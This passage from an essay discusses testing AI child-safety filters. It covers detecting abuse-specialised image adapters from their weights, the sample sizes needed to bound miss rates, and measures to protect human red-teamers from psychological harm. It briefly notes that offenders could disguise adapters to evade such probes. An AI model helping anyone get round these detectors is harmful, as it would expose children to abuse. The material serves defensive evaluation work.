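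WebWire reports that the method identified adapters specialised for CSAM with 100% accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on how many adapters were tested. By the $3/n$ rule, a perfect result on 30 adapters would still allow a miss rate as high as about 10%. The false positive rate matters too, because people publish thousands of model variants every month. If a website screened 5,000 harmless adapters a month with a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag 50, and its staff could not legally check them by generating abuse images.

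*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a cheaper method that does not run the model at all. It splits each layer's change into components,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the strengths $\sigma_i$. The vector $u_1$ is the direction in which the adapter can change the layer's output most. The researchers join the $u_1$ vectors from all the layers into one long list, and found that it reveals the subject on which someone trained the adapter. But this is a method based on weights alone, the general type that Gaussian probing outperformed when superficial features could mislead it.

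Both methods detect what someone has specialised a model to do. They don't measure how likely a general, unadapted model is to produce abuse material in response to a clever prompt. An offender might also learn to train an adapter that looks harmless to the probe. According to WebWire, this would take careful alteration, but showing that the probe tolerates accidental differences between adapters is weaker evidence than testing it against people who try to disguise a harmful one.

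These methods have limited benefit for text filters. A filter outputs only a score, so testing it produces no illegal material. The difficulty is obtaining the test text, and these methods do not help with that. Similar probes might one day identify language models that someone has adapted to write abuse stories, but they would not measure how often a filter misses those stories.

### Protecting the people who do the testing

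Even if the law permitted this work, it could still harm testers. WebWire notes that repeatedly generating heinous images can harm evaluators psychologically. Writing descriptions of abuse may affect people differently from seeing images of it, since a writer has to imagine the offender's point of view. Employers can limit exposure, screen applicants and offer support, but it is hard to find evidence on how well these measures work for people who test child-safety filters.

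The amount of exposure is easier to estimate. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every one of the 30,000 forbidden texts needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the reading takes 500 hours. With a limit of two hours a day per person, that is 250 working days in total, or 25 each for ten people. The limit protects individuals, but sharing the work increases the number of people who have to read about abuse.

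Much of that reading may be unnecessary. If an authorised body has already labelled the texts, its staff need to check only those that the filter lets through. A filter with a 1% miss rate would let through 300 texts, which two people could read in about five hours in total. Wrong labels among the blocked texts would go unnoticed, but a second reader could check a small random sample to see how common they are.

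Screening should help people avoid work that is likely to harm them and keep out those who want access to abuse material. An open contest like Anthropic's public demonstration would be unsuitable, because anyone could use the prize as an excuse to produce such material. A small group of vetted testers is safer, but a filter retrained on their attacks may become tuned to their habits, and results from six people are weak evidence of what a large population of offenders could do.

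Some of the advice for other filters could also harm testers in child-safety work. The injury team concluded that contractors should look for the most egregious failures, and a bonus for finding them would normally make sense. Here, that bonus would pay people to imagine the worst abuse they could. An hourly wage avoids this, and testers can look for plain failures on a stand-in subject first. Supervisors also need to let people stop without losing pay, because otherwise those who need the money most will be the least likely to stop.

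Publishing every attempt would help other researchers check the results of a child-safety test, but it would also spread abusive text and might teach offenders how to evade the filter. Testers can instead publish their rules, the hours they spent, the number of attempts and the general kinds of failure, and leave the texts with an organization legally allowed to hold them. Another team could then apply to repeat the analysis there.

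An employer could find out whether its protections work by asking testers about sleep, distress and intrusive thoughts before they start, during the work and several months after they finish. Comparing teams with different daily limits would show more than asking whether people liked the counselling. Someone outside management should collect the answers, because testers may hide their distress if they think they could lose their job over it. The survey must also include people who leave early, since they may be those the work harmed most.
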